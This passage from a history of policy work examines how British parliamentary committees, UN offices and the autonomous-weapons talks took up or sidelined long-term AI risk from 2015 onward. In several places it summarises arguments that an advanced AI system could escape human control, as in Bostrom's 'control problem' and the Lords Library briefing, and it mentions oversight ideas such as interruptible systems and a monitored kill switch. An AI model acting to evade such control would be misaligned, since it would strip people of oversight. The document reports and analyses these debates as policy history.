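In the introduction, the MPs quote a warning by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The rest of the report deals almost entirely with nearer-term problems. The chapter on ethics and law quotes Cotton-Barratt on why nobody could fully explain AlphaGo's play, on medical privacy and on who should help govern AI, but not on loss of control. The passage on safety recommends ways to verify that a system works as intended. It mentions research by DeepMind and Oxford on systems that people can safely interrupt, and the paper by Amodei and colleagues. The report therefore includes technical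 work that researchers concerned with long-term risks wanted, but omits their main reason for wanting it.

The committee agreed with the trade body techUK that it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but it wanted careful scrutiny of AI to begin at once and proposed a new institution to do this.

### Price's standing body

One submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt only with the long term. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded CSER, sent it in a personal capacity in April 2016. He began with the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 tried to estimate what an "ultra-intelligent machine" would be worth. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy at £100 thousand million, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain",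 meaning that the effect could be a loss of that size instead of a gain.

Price thought that people knew little more about the outcome fifty years later, but that the incentive had changed. Each step towards very capable AI would be worth a great deal of money, so companies would keep going whether or not anyone had prepared for the result.

Price cited the same survey of AI researchers as the White House did, and also said that AGI might be "decades away". American officials concluded that long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, but Price concluded that the government needed an institution that would last for decades, because the field would keep changing and no single decision could settle the matter. He asked for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, in which technologists, academics and policymakers would monitor AI and advise on its long-term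 future. He said its focus had to be "explicitly on long-term issues", because short-term concerns would otherwise always take priority.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a "standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence". Like the body Price had proposed, it would be permanent and advisory, with members from several fields. But the MPs wanted it based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, instead of under the government's chief scientist. It would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments in AI". This remit allowed it to study AGI but didn't require it to, so it lacked the safeguard Price had asked for. The committee went further than Price in one respect, because it also wanted advice on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress.

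Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's executive director, later offered this sequence as evidence that the centre's advice had mattered, though he accepted that influence was hard to prove. The MPs' own account of where the idea came from gives little support to the view that Price influenced them. Just before the recommendation, they describe two other proposals. The joint submission proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, named after Baroness Warnock's examination of the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Geoff Mulgan, head of the innovation foundation Nesta, had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission in a talk to the Turing Institute in February 2016, two months before Price wrote. The MPs cite Price on a different point, that general AI did not yet exist.

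In an earlier report on big data, the committee had recommended a Council of Data Ethics, which the government was already setting up inside the Turing Institute. This probably explains why the committee wanted the commission based there, and perhaps why it proposed a commission at all.

Price may have influenced the recommendation, but he was one of several people asking for something similar. The evidence of influence is stronger for the joint submission, which CSER contributed to, because the committee named it as a source of the idea. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that both submissions led to invitations to give evidence in Parliament. Cotton-Barratt did appear, but Price is not among the 12 witnesses the committee listed, so even if he was invited, he did not testify in that inquiry.

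### From a commission on AI to a centre for data

In a letter of 21 October 2016, reported by Tech Monitor, the Turing Institute welcomed the committee's report and offered to take a leading role.

Ministers were slower to respond. On 30 November Theresa May, then Prime Minister, mentioned the MPs' report in a letter replying to a separate group of advisers (10 Downing Street, 2016). She said the report made the case for a government strategy and stressed scientific and technical skills. On 19 December the government answered a question about whether the White House's recommendations applied to Britain (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). It pointed to work on machine learning at the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, and to the Society's joint project on data governance with the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences.

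The government formally replied to the committee on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day, in a Royal Society statement (2017), the leaders of the academies' joint project welcomed "the government's signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the right principles and regulation. The government seems to have left the design of any new body to a second group of advisers, who focused on data.

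In January 2018, Theresa May outlined plans for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in a speech at Davos. The British Academy's *Response to Prime Minister's speech on national centre for ethical oversight* (2018) describes the plans as reflecting calls by the Academy and the Royal Society for a "stewardship body". The centre was set up that year to advise on how to maximise the benefits of data-enabled technologies, including AI, and had an independent board.

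Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the centre's structure and remit were fairly similar to what Price had proposed, and noted that a senior member of the Cambridge centres sat on the board. The comparison of structure is fair, but the two bodies had little in common in purpose. Price had wanted an institution for the long-term future of AI, while this one was mainly meant to get value from data responsibly. The academies had as much incentive as CSER to claim credit, but their account fits the centre's name and the government's statements of the previous winter much better. Price's influence at this stage is no more than plausible.

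The centre moved further from his idea over time. It announced a "refreshed advisory board" and a new focus on "enabling trustworthy innovation in the real-world" on its blog (later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit blog). In June 2023 its interim chair, the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence, wrote to the technology secretary about the public debate on AI. Lawrence (2023) supported the government's plan to rely on existing regulators while watching for new problems, and warned against "being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He wanted attention to stay on practical measures, such as the Online Safety Bill and a standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms.

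Lawrence wrote in the first person and signed with several other titles, so the letter may not represent the centre's official position. Whether he was right depends on how likely the threats are. But Price had predicted that a body without an explicit long-term remit would prioritise short-term concerns, and by 2023 the centre's chair was recommending this to a minister.

In February 2024 the government renamed the centre. The UK Government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* explains that the new name better reflected its work on tools for the responsible adoption of AI. The advisory body was supposed to carry on Price's idea of a permanent institution, but the department broke it up in January 2025, after less than seven years. Its work passed to the Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's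 *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Asked about this in October, the minister Ian Murray replied that the renaming had not changed the centre's remit, although its functions had evolved over time (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025).

### The Lords inquiry of 2017–18

The House of Lords appointed a committee on 29 June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Bostrom, the best-known writer on superintelligence, appeared on its opening panel with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, according to the UK Parliament's list of oral evidence. He could therefore make his case to the Lords in person, which he had not done at the Commons hearings.

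The UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* reported 207 submissions that autumn. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives a final figure of 223, plus 22 oral presentations. The law firm Covington counted 280 witnesses in all, which would leave 57 people for the hearings if Ó hÉigeartaigh's written total is right. Witnesses usually appeared in panels, so his 22 is probably the number of sessions.

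CSER and its sister institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sent evidence. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the committee then asked them for more on specific subjects, including existential risk, AI safety and horizon scanning (looking for early signs of new problems), and asked to visit Cambridge for presentations. He counted three such visits, to Cambridge, DeepMind and the BBC. He heard informally that the submissions had been influential and that their material was displayed at committee meetings.

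The requests and the visit are good evidence that the Lords wanted to hear from these researchers, but they do not show that the researchers changed a recommendation. *AI in the UK*, which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published on 16 April 2018, cites work by CSER and its partners, including a report on malicious uses of AI. No one had to accept that AGI was possible to take malicious use seriously, because criminals and hostile states could misuse the systems that existed in 2018. Covington's summary gives most prominence to the committee's five principles for an ethical code covering all sectors.

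Unlike its Commons counterpart, the committee was temporary. UK Parliament notes that it ceased to exist on the day it reported, before the government replied on 28 June. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes the reply as broadly supportive. Ministers said the new data ethics centre, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council would together address the opportunities and problems of AI. The committee could not call anyone back a year later to ask whether these bodies had done so.

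Individual peers could still speak, including the astronomer Martin Rees, CSER's other academic co-founder and one of the few advisers with a seat in the legislature they advise. When the House debated the report that November, Rees (2018) welcomed it as "timely and balanced" in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later addressed existential risk directly but briefly in its 2024 report on large language models. It saw a "non-zero likelihood" that existential risks would materialise, though not within three years. In the debate recorded in House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a peer quoted the phrase and was not very reassured by the three-year timeframe.

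### Why the submissions were cautious

The United Nations panel on digital cooperation also held an open call. It received 108 submissions and chose six for presentation at a "virtual town hall", including one from researchers at CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Being chosen means that the organisers found a submission useful or its authors worth hearing, but not that they acted on it.

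The UN figures come from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who gave them when asked whether there was evidence that CSER's advice to governments had mattered. He led one of the submitting centres, so he had an obvious interest in the answer. He was also candid about what the submissions had not tried to do.

The submissions mostly summarised published research and made sensible recommendations that few people would oppose. Occasionally they tried to keep concern about long-term risk respectable. A submission might state that many experts thought AGI plausible at some point, on a very uncertain timescale, and that safe development deserved to be taken seriously. It would not claim that AI posed an imminent threat to human existence. The milder statement was meant to counter the view that AI safety was nonsense, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect it to lead to action.

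His reason was that open calls are a poor way to influence policy on anything controversial, because committees receive a great many submissions and a few pages cannot answer a doubtful reader's objections. But a centre could gain a reputation as a reliable source. An official who already worried about long-term risk could more easily justify meeting a group that a parliamentary committee had cited than an unknown one working on an odd subject, and the difficult conversations could then take place in private. He mentioned later workshops with a government department, but conceded that it was hard to separate the submissions' effect from that of the Oxford and Cambridge names, the centres' academic record and meetings that would have happened anyway.

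One later case fits his account. Simon Beard of CSER sent written evidence to the Commons in 2016 on the uncertainty of long-term AI risks, but did not appear as a witness. Some years later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning called him and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre to discuss risks from technology. CSER's standing had probably grown, though a committee on risk would have had reason to call people like Beard anyway.

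The caution also had drawbacks. Recommendations that nobody opposes are often ones the government would have adopted anyway, which is partly why the influence of these submissions is hard to demonstrate. Sceptics were not always as cautious. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had not read most of the submissions, remembered some that dismissed or ridiculed existential risk from AI as conceptually nonsensical. If sceptics argue at full strength while the other side softens its case, a committee looking for the middle ground will place it too close to the sceptics. MPs also could not tell whether a mild submission reflected what its writers believed or what they expected readers to accept.

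Price was direct, and the committee's recommendation resembled the uncontroversial half of his proposal, a standing advisory body, but left out the contested half, its long-term purpose. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that open calls are a poor way to advance contested points. But it also suggests that winning the uncontroversial half achieved little. Once a body existed with no duty to study the long term, its leaders and ministers could direct it to whatever seemed urgent. Pressing harder for a long-term purpose between 2016 and 2018, while the government was deciding what the new institution would be for, might have done more good than making several agreeable recommendations. It might also have failed, and the centres might have lost some of the access they were building.

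The mild wording was at least accurate, since nobody in 2016 knew whether or when AGI would arrive. Parliament's own staff now use similar wording. The House of Lords Library tells peers that some experts think future autonomous systems could evade human control, and that the likelihood is uncertain. The submissions may have helped make such statements respectable, but chatbots that peers could try for themselves probably did much more.

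## United Nations offices and meetings on AI

Before governments have agreed on anything about AI, United Nations (UN) staff can bring experts and diplomats together, train officials and journalists, publish reports, and coordinate the plans of different agencies. They cannot impose rules on member states, and the states must approve any text issued on behalf of the whole membership, such as UNESCO's later recommendation on the ethics of AI. Nobody has to respond to what an expert says at a UN meeting, whereas the British government did reply to the Commons committee.

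Each office also has to stay within its mandate. Staff choose the speakers, but a crime institute's events must relate in some way to crime, and a telecommunications agency's to networks or development. No UN agency was set up to deal with long-term risk, so researchers who wanted to raise it in 2015 needed a host whose mandate covered a related subject.

### The Secretary-General's scientists

Ban Ki-moon, who was Secretary-General until the end of 2016, already had a board of eminent scientists to advise him. In UNMIL's *Remarks at Handover of Scientific Advisory Board Summary Report* (2016), a speech posted by the UN mission in Liberia, he recalled that a panel on global sustainability had suggested the board. IISD (2016), a research institute that reports on development policy, says the board was set up in 2014 and had 25 members. UNESCO hosted the board, and its director-general, Irina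 Bokova, was the chair.

The board's task was to advise on science, technology and innovation for sustainable development, and this focus largely determined what it discussed. Leopoldina's *Science, central to Paris Climate Agreement and Sustainable Development* (2015), a news item from Germany's national academy of sciences, describes the board's meeting in St Petersburg in December 2015. The members discussed the climate agreement that governments had just reached in Paris, the better use of data, and the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that all UN members had adopted that year. They also finished a study of the "Top Challenges for the Future of Humanity", which might naturally have covered existential risk.

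The board delivered its final report on 18 September 2016. The American Institute of Physics's *UN Report Promotes Science as Key to Sustainable Development and Sound Decision-Making* reprints the report's ten main findings, none of which mentions AI. The closest is about the growing flow of scientific data, which the board thought had "great potential for good" if managed well. The summaries by IISD and by TWAS (2016), an academy of sciences for the developing world, don't mention AI either. The chapters may discuss AI somewhere, but the board evidently did not consider it important enough for a finding.

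The mandate explains the absence of a finding on AI better than the date or a lack of expertise does. A member who wanted such a finding would have had to argue that AI mattered more to poverty or the climate than research funding or science education did, and in 2016 that would have been a hard case to make. The date does not explain the absence, because the White House published its own report on AI less than a month later. A lack of expertise doesn't explain it very well either, since one member, Shankar Sastry, was dean of engineering at Berkeley and had worked on robotics.

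The board complained that governments often base decisions on short-term interests, and pointed out that almost 25 years had passed between scientists' first warnings about climate change and the Paris agreement. Researchers worried about AI were making much the same complaint about their own subject.

### The side event of October 2015

The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) was the office that brought long-term risk to the UN. On 7 October 2015, UNICRI and Georgia's mission to the UN held a side event at UN headquarters in New York. Most of it concerned national plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Georgia was the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's help, and it wanted to help others do the same. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

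Tegmark and Bostrom spoke about AI at the end of the meeting. In *AI safety at the United Nations*, Tegmark (2015) noted that he begins almost two hours into the recording and Bostrom about 20 minutes later. UNICRI and the Future of Humanity Institute both date the meeting to 7 October. Gizmodo gives 14 October, but that was the day Tegmark posted his note.

Gizmodo reported that Tegmark and Bostrom both thought AI could do enormous good and asked how it might get out of control. It also quoted an article that Tegmark had written the year before with Hawking, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek, which British MPs would cite in 2016. The four wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Bostrom's talk was about the long-term question, whereas diplomats who deal with nuclear or chemical weapons spend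 most of their time on who has control.

Bostrom started with existential risk in general. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes him as saying that all the really big existential risks come from human activity. People have survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, he said, but this century they will introduce things that have never existed before. The reasoning is that humanity's long survival suggests natural hazards rarely cause human extinction, but there is no comparable record for new technologies. This is a good reason not to take comfort from past survival, but it doesn't show how large the new risks are or whether AI is the worst of them.

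Bostrom then described the "control problem" of keeping a superintelligent system under human control. He warned that several obvious solutions seem plausible but fail on closer examination. He thought people would need a working solution before they built such a system, because afterwards might be too late. He therefore called for a new field of technical research that would attract first-rate mathematicians and computer scientists, and for close cooperation between safety researchers and AI developers. He wanted everyone involved in long-range AI projects to accept a "common good principle" of developing superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, not only for individuals or companies.

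These requests were modest, and the delegates could do very little about them, because universities and funders build research fields and AI developers would have had to adopt the principle. Bostrom does not appear to have asked for a resolution, a treaty or a UN body. A delegate he fully convinced could have reported home that the subject was serious, and perhaps that somebody should fund research.

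Unlike Gizmodo's account of the meeting, UNICRI's doesn't name either speaker or mention superintelligence. It describes a briefing on the "current and likely future capabilities" of AI and robotics, and explains that terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver chemical or nuclear materials. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke of a collective responsibility to prevent "deliberate misuse". A crime institute had good reason to emphasise misuse, which requires someone with bad intentions whom the police can look for. But governments that relied on its summary would have missed Bostrom's main point, that a system could escape control even if everyone who built it meant well.

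### From a briefing to a centre

The briefing seems to have led mostly to further briefings. UNICRI held one in The Hague on 30 November 2015, during the annual conference of states party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The deputy head of the organisation that enforces the convention liked the idea of robots detecting chemicals in places too dangerous for inspectors. Other participants worried about criminals and terrorists. UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) also records, in one sentence, that progress towards AGI or superintelligence "may even pose societal risks of an existential nature". This went further than the New York account, but nobody seems to have proposed a response.

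A year later Irakli Beridze, the UNICRI adviser who ran the AI programme, gave a presentation in The Hague. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016), include one headed "An Existential Risk?". Four others give examples of how AI could serve the development goals, such as forecasting disease outbreaks or helping small producers find markets. Several deal with drones, including one that carried radioactive material onto the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in April 2015. The slides give more space to past events and his audience's areas of work than to long-term risk, though slides are poor evidence of what a speaker emphasised.

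Sources differ on when the programme began. UNICRI and Beridze's slides give 2015, but IISD (2017) gives 2014, as does a biography of Beridze from I4ADA, an institute concerned with online accountability. He may have begun work on the programme before UNICRI launched it.

In February 2017 UNICRI held a two-day training workshop in Cambridge for journalists and security professionals. The university's Centre for Risk Studies, which is part of its business school and separate from CSER, hosted the event. The speakers included Kyle Scott of Bostrom's institute, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre, and people from the security company Darktrace and the engineers' association IEEE. UNICRI's *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017) gives most prominence to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield who campaigned against autonomous weapons. Sharkey thought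 the danger lay in how people applied AI, not in its development. He hoped such workshops would stop journalists from filling their reports with "terminators".

Sharkey's view fits autonomous weapons well, because people decide to build and use them. It directly contradicts what Bostrom had told the delegates in New York, since on his account a control problem could arise from development itself. UNICRI had now let both positions be heard without having to choose between them, which is one advantage of holding meetings over drafting an agreed text.

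UNICRI was meanwhile setting up a permanent office. Smith announced plans for a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on 29 September 2016, and on 7 September 2017 she signed an agreement with the Dutch ambassador to open it in The Hague. The Dutch foreign ministry and the city supported the centre. In an early description, UNICRI said it planned to improve understanding of the "risk-benefit duality" of AI and robotics, meaning that the same technologies can do both good and harm. It planned expert meetings, conferences, training, workshops for policymakers and a risk assessment.

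### The "destabilise the world" headlines

The centre soon received press coverage of the kind Sharkey had complained about. IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* followed a report in the *Guardian* and called the warning "scary-as-hell". The article's quotations from Beridze, taken from an interview with the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf*, are much milder. He thought AI carried great risks and could cause instability "if societies do not adapt quickly enough", but he also said that UNICRI certainly did not want to argue for banning or slowing the technology. He said the centre would "not be a talking club" and that UNICRI wanted to start concrete projects for the development goals.

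The headline dropped the condition and presented one adviser's remark as a warning from the whole institute. It did have some basis, since UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes a concern that automation could put many people out of work and lead to social instability through mass migration and rising crime, with developing countries suffering most. But readers who saw the headline next to a mention of "killer robots" could easily have assumed that the UN was worried about machines taking over, rather than about instability caused by unemployment.

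Beridze's promise that the office would not be a talking club was harder to keep. Such an office can do little besides hold meetings, train people and publish, and most of the activities UNICRI had planned involved some form of discussion.

### The turn to policing

By the time UNICRI had a host agreement for the centre, it was describing the centre's purpose more narrowly, as addressing the risks and benefits of AI "from the perspective of crime and security". UNICRI argued that no international forum existed for discussing AI in law enforcement, and in July 2018 it held a global meeting on the subject with INTERPOL, the international police organisation. They presented the meeting's report in New York in April 2019, at an event described in UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019). About 150 people attended, including Norwegian investigators and people from the New York police, NATO's communications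 agency, Google, and PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crimes would happen.

Georgia was again one of the sponsors, but the subject had changed since 2015. The panellists discussed how police could use AI, how criminals might misuse it, and how to protect human rights while police forces adopted it. Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, then UNICRI's director, warned that the risk of harm was too great to lose sight of the law, and that turning legal principles into code would not be easy.

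This work dealt with real risks. For example, a program trained on past arrests can send police back to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled most heavily. Police forces were buying such tools at the time, so UNICRI's advice could make a practical difference, and was much more likely to do so than its single sentence on superintelligence. But UNICRI also used the meetings to encourage police to use AI while advising them on its dangers, and an office in that position may find it awkward to recommend against buying a tool.

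UNICRI had come to the long-term question through an analogy between AI and weapons of mass destruction. Once the centre had partners and regular meetings of its own, it concentrated on the subject for which it had a clear mandate. There is no sign that anyone ordered it to drop the long-term question.

### AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, took a more optimistic approach. It held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors. Twenty UN agencies were partners and about 500 people took part. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), the aim was to speed up the use of AI against poverty, hunger, disease and other problems that the development goals cover.

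Stuart Russell gave the clearest warning about controlling AI. He compared its designers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. Russell argued that people have a long history of specifying the wrong purpose, and he called for "human-compatible AI". Soares had raised the same concern with the White House.

Urs Gasser of Harvard described a slower loss of control, in which people hand over their judgements to machines until the machines in effect decide which questions matter. This does not require superintelligence. Robert Kirkpatrick, director of Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation unit, said that existing legal instruments did not deal with AI's risks, especially those of "generalized AI". He could imagine an international convention one day.

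These remarks took up little of the summit. In ITU's 87-page report, the section on AI's perils fills two pages, while examples of useful applications fill 11. Russell and Gasser share one paragraph of the perils section, with no follow-up, and the rest deals with autonomous weapons, crime, and whether technology can solve social problems at all. None of the 16 working groups was about losing control of AI, although the group on ethics discussed a "kill switch". Its rapporteur suggested monitoring what an AI system does, working out how risky that is, and deciding at what point to switch it off. The group's closing recommendation was to prioritize AI's impact on developing countries. In another chapter, ITU noted that participants disagreed about whether humans would still have a role in the future ("not necessarily, according to some participants!") and moved on to jobs and inequality.

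The page counts suggest that the subject of a meeting strongly affects what experts contribute, though they are a crude measure and ITU staff decided what went into the report. For example, Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, had written about extreme risks for years, but ITU quotes him on software that reads text aloud to people who cannot read and on robots that share what they have learned.

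The development goals dominated because the organisers had chosen them as the theme in advance. All UN members had already adopted the goals, so ITU could organise a summit around them without asking governments for a new decision, and each partner agency was responsible for at least one goal. ITU also had its own interest in the theme. Its report argues that developing countries cannot benefit from AI without mass digitisation, and that this requires affordable broadband, which is "central to ITU's mission".

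Speakers also made a serious argument for these priorities. Robert Opp of the World Food Programme reminded participants that 800 million people did not have enough to eat. Moustapha Cissé of Facebook said that the American debate about self-driving trucks concerned 3.5 million drivers, 96 per cent of them men, while a tool that detected whitefly on cassava could help around 30 million Ugandans. He suspected that AI researchers were working mainly on white men's problems, and a Ugandan delegate might reasonably have counted superintelligence among them.

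Leading researchers at the summit did not suggest that the subject was urgent either, so officials who wanted to put it off could cite them. Bengio, who had signed the 2015 open letter, told participants that AI was "very, very far" from human level. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and well-known critic of deep learning, agreed that strong AI was not nearly as close as many people believed.

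The summit could not adopt binding decisions, but it did produce ideas for institutions. Marcus proposed an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who later chaired the Chinese government's expert committee, wanted a "global knowledge alliance" so that everyone would at least clearly understand where the technology stood. Member states did not create a standing scientific panel until 2025. In the meantime, ITU (2018) published a compendium of UN agencies' work on AI, in which ITU secretary-general Houlin Zhao called for collaboration on "safe, trusted and inclusive AI".

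### The capacity-building plan of 2019

ITU then led an attempt to coordinate these agencies. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, where the heads of the UN's agencies meet, produced *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019). It is an internal plan for helping governments, mainly those of developing countries, build what they need to use and manage AI, such as internet connections, data, trained people and suitable laws.

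Outside experts supplied much of the starting material. ITU asked Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for an independent contribution, which Gasser and his colleague Ryan Budish delivered in August 2018. Officials from across the UN then revised the plan over several sessions of a committee on programmes. At one session, the committee asked ITU to focus more clearly on the "bottom billion", the people living in extreme poverty in low- and middle-income countries, and the final text refers to them repeatedly. This was a reasonable change for agencies that exist to serve those people, and it shows that an internal committee can redirect a text without any government taking part.

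The plan's drafters sorted its nine commitments into three groups by how much was known about the effects of AI. Where they felt certain, they recommended immediate action, such as helping to connect the half of the world that was still offline. Where they had strong hypotheses but too little evidence, they recommended gathering data and involving more people from developing countries. The third group covered areas where the technology was too new, its "medium- and long-term implications too speculative", or the possible responses too undeveloped.

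The plan does not discuss AI systems that escape human control. Its closest recommendation is that people, not algorithms, should make the final decisions that affect work. Long-term risk would fit best in the last group of commitments, which are to support local start-ups, to let firms test products under relaxed rules while limiting the harm, and to maintain "strong ethical and human rights guardrails". The guardrails are meant to keep AI from advancing faster than society's capacity to protect people, especially the poorest. They consist of technical and ethical standards, reviews of existing UN instruments, protection for workers and against bias, and help for governments with laws against the criminal use of AI.

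The drafters treated uncertainty mainly as a reason to experiment within limits, whereas Russell and his colleagues had treated it as a reason to fund safety research as insurance. Both responses are sensible for most technologies, where a failed experiment affects a limited number of people and everyone can learn from it. They are no longer equally sensible if a single failure could be irreversible. A development plan for the poorest countries was perhaps not the place to decide between them, since very few of those countries were likely to build advanced AI themselves. But they would still have to live with the consequences if someone else did, and the plan did not help them judge that risk or raise it with the countries that might cause it.

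The commitments also required little of the agencies. The plan lists measures that the UN system "may consider pursuing", and leaves the priorities and the choice of lead agencies to a later workplan. Even so, the International Monetary Fund declined to endorse the plan, citing the scope of its mandate and its legal status.

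## Expert testimony in the autonomous weapons talks

Governments ran the talks on autonomous weapons, and any one of them could block a decision, whereas UN staff could hold a conference on AI without asking every government first. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its rules on specific weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in protocols, so a binding rule on autonomous weapons would probably become another protocol.

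The 128 parties decide by consensus, which ensures that the states bound by a new rule support it but lets any one of them block a proposal. They banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, before any army had fielded them. Delegates repeatedly cited that ban in 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots. In 2003 the parties added a protocol on unexploded munitions left behind after a war, but they have not prohibited or restricted another type of weapon since the laser ban. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions did so elsewhere in 2008, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which cites the *Guardian*.

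### The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) quotes the mandate on its page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The chair, a French ambassador, would report on the discussion "under his own responsibility", so no government had to agree with the report's contents. The parties held two more informal meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance rose from 87 states in 2014 to 90 and then 94, which Stop Killer Robots (2016) called unusually high for such meetings.

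The 2014 meeting opened with a debate between Noel Sharkey and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who wanted a ban. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Sharkey worried that nobody could guarantee that an autonomous weapon would predictably follow these rules. Campaigners gave the example of a robot that mistakes children with toy guns for soldiers.

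Arkin told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that he didn't know how to end war but thought he knew how to make it "more humane". Under his approach, engineers would program legal and ethical standards into the weapon, which would check each situation against them.

Sharkey and Arkin used different standards of comparison. Sharkey wanted a guarantee that the weapons would follow the law, which no army can give for its soldiers either. Arkin's weapons would be an improvement if they broke the law less often than soldiers do. But his approach requires someone to write the legal rules in a form that a machine can apply on a battlefield, and Amodei and colleagues had trouble writing such rules even for an office-cleaning robot.

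### What Russell told the delegates

Stuart Russell addressed the second meeting in April 2015. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he recalls that his job was to explain autonomy, judge whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and weigh their advantages and disadvantages.

He explained autonomy with a chess program. Its programmers write the code but don't choose the moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise selects its own target, with no need for self-awareness or malice. It chooses based on what its camera detects, which the operator could not know when launching it.

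Russell thought autonomous weapons could be built sooner than others on his side of the debate had said. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had said that such weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Small drones could already fly through narrow windows, and the software in self-driving cars could already track people. Russell thought a weapon was in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because armies would accept one that worked 80 per cent of the time and could send three if they were worried about failure.

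Russell then said that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because none would need its own operator, a few people could launch them all at once. He called this a cheap and scalable weapon of mass destruction. He chose the argument because he thought that moral appeals would not sway governments that distrusted each other, but that a threat to their own security might.

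Russell also raised long-term risk. Mark Gubrud, who delivered ICRAC's opening statement, wrote an account of the meeting for the American journal The New Atlantis (2015). He reported that Russell asked whether people should begin by arming AI, given "long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", and that China's delegation cited Russell's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent AI. China's statement was not yet online when Gubrud wrote, but if he heard it correctly, a major power had raised superintelligence at a disarmament meeting six months before Bostrom spoke at the UN in New York. Gubrud did not report that anyone proposed to act on the statement.

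Paul Scharre, who had worked on US policy for autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, spoke in the same session. He wanted people involved in attacks both as moral agents and as a "human fuse" in case something went wrong. He also worried about how one country's weapons would react to another's. In 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other so quickly that a leading US share index briefly lost almost a tenth of its value. The market recovered most of the loss, but an accidental "flash war" might not be reversible, and countries would keep their programs secret from each other.

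Scharre proposed that governments negotiate "rules of the road" and "firebreaks" for armed autonomous systems. Gubrud asked whether such talks would legalize the weapons as much as make them safe. His objection has some merit, because a government that helps write rules for a weapon accepts that someone will own it. But if a ban fails, rules against accidental escalation would still be useful.

After testifying, Russell was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British. Cuba and Pakistan had already endorsed a ban, so their approval is poor evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

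### The case for relying on existing law

The U.S. Delegation (2015) told that year's meeting that the use of autonomous weapons, like that of any other weapon, would have to comply with applicable law. The White House report of 2016 largely left the subject to later work. American and British delegates generally argued that automatic target identification could make attacks faster and more accurate, and so reduce the danger to civilians. Britain told the 2015 meeting that it saw no use for a "fully autonomous weapon system", yet it opposed a treaty. These two positions are compatible if a government fears that a treaty would also cover less autonomous systems that it wants.

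Supporters of autonomous weapons also denied that using them would leave nobody accountable for unlawful killing. A commander who launches an attack with criminal intent or criminal negligence is already responsible for it. Some states thought their national procedures for reviewing new weapons were enough.
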